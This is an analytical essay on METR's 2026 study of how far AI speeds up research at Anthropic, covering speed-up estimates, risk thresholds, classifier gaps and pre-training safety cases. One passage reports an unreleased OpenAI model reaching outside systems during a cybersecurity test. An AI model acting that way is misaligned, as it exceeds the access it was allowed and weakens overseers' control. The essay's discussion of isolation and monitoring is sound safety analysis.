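METR agreed with Anthropic because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. This evidence helps to show that the decision was right, but it arrived after the model's release, so Anthropic couldn't have used it to make the decision. The lack of reports is also weak evidence about work inside AI companies, because they keep that work private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic relied heavily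 on evidence that the public couldn't see, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

METR's most important objection to Anthropic's argument was that Anthropic had asked whether a model could automate research, but had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR thought such a speedup could also add to the danger.

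By August 2026, Anthropic was comparing its models with a threshold that Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal by that point, and to be monitoring all of its AI development.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published that month, covered models up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code added to the company's products, and that AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its pace. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", though with noticeably less conviction,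 and that its best task-based tests had saturated.

Anthropic's safety margin had become much smaller and harder to measure. When METR judged GPT-5, a week-long task was 17 times as long as the model's horizon. A year later, Anthropic's claim depended on the difference between "significantly faster" and "twice as fast", which saturated tests could not measure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the company's report but didn't.

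### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff did so from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training methods, computing power, staff numbers, code output and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

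METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. According to the study, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in a year as it had in the previous two.

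The estimate depends heavily on which models the calculation includes. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. In thezvi's view, someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that there had been a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the one in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included data on newer unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives the estimates that result from other choices.

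| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, with the newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR researchers' overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise them) |

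The 1.4 is the most important of these figures for a sceptic. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If so, part of the apparent acceleration is the company catching up with its competitors. The 95% interval may also be too narrow if the researchers chose October 2025 as the dividing date after seeing when the trend changed.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but says this figure is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Rodriguez explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. The start of the acceleration is therefore poor evidence of AI's effect, and the case for the 80%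 rests mostly on material the public can't see.

In informal Slack polls, employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Earlier in the year, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that gain. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and doesn't help with the rest, they finish all of it only about twice as fast. The 12-fold figure and METR's twofold estimate could both be right.

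Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

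METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had removed material. It could also say whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR told readers that they would have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Even with the full evidence, METR's team disagreed, and both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it into an overall assessment.

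### Acceleration before autonomy

For AI research, the argument from weak autonomy is that a model that can't run a long project by itself can't dangerously speed up AI progress. At Anthropic, people still ran the projects, but METR estimates that progress doubled, mostly because of AI. If METR is right, AI had this effect before it had the autonomy that was supposed to be necessary. METR had raised this possibility in its review six months earlier.

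In a research project, a person may choose the question while an agent writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. The person supplies the judgement that agents lack, and each agent needs to work alone only for hours, so this arrangement doesn't require an agent that could finish a month-long project. The person also spends less time on code and can try more ideas.

A doubling in the pace of progress is not itself a catastrophe, but it is a step towards what METR fears, which is that AI might speed up its own development so much that extreme abilities emerge suddenly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR said that the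 public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold depends partly on what the threshold measures. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks it looks as though Anthropic has, and a doubling of the total pace would support her. But in August Anthropic compared research with AI to research without it. If the total pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7, which is short of two. AI's multiple would reach two if the total pace were 2.7 times the old one, which is within METR's range.

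The twofold threshold is also a matter of judgement. OpenAI's strictest threshold, Critical, requires progress at five times the 2024 speed, so a doubling could trigger safeguards at one company and still be far below OpenAI's threshold. The risk is not known to jump at either level.

Lorica notes that much of the study's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not apply to more complex work. But METR lists reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration, including that automating more research tasks could speed it up further. Thezvi thinks the result should have surprised nobody, and cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does almost all of it by the end of that year. Todd's dates assume that AI will automate the hardest parts of research as quickly as the easier ones,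 but the models' weak judgement is some reason to doubt this.

Even if the models crossed the threshold only at the end of METR's study, the warning came late. METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, 16 weeks after the report's coverage of Anthropic's models ended. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best horizon can double in 16 weeks. If the July models had already crossed the threshold, Anthropic's planned improvements to security and monitoring were due before anyone outside the company knew they were needed.

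### What replaces the argument

When a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to cause a harm, it has to argue that safeguards would stop the model or its user. McCandlish promised Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stands relative to its policy, along with new steps to strengthen safety and security.

Unlike a model's inability to do a task, safeguards need upkeep. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, the company's classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic didn't notice at the time. After finding the gap, the company revised its earlier rating of some chemical and biological risks. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best time horizon grows about eightfold in eleven months. A developer that had switched from relying on weak autonomy to relying on a filter could therefore be unprotected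 without knowing it while its models became much more capable.

OpenAI changed its safeguards after one of its unreleased models reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems and began rewriting its safety rules. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and resumed it on 28 August.

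In September, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare safety cases before training. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a safety case has to show that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. Developers can't test a model before they train it, so an inability argument would have to rest on a forecast. A safety case based on Kwa and colleagues' headline trend of March 2025 would have underestimated GPT-6 Astra's horizon by a factor of about seven.

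A safety case written before training would therefore have to rely mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, with safeguards that would hold even if the model turned out much more able than expected. Developers could also split a training run into stages and test the model after each one, replacing one long forecast with several short ones. This would only help if the tests still worked, and Anthropic's best research tests had already saturated.

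A pause gives developers time to build these safeguards. While METR was studying Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down improvements to its models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Researchers could still use existing models during a pause in training, and Anthropic's staff reported their largest gains with a model that the company had already trained and was using internally. If researchers use such models to improve methods during the pause, progress could jump when training resumes, so the pause would also have to limit how researchers use existing models.
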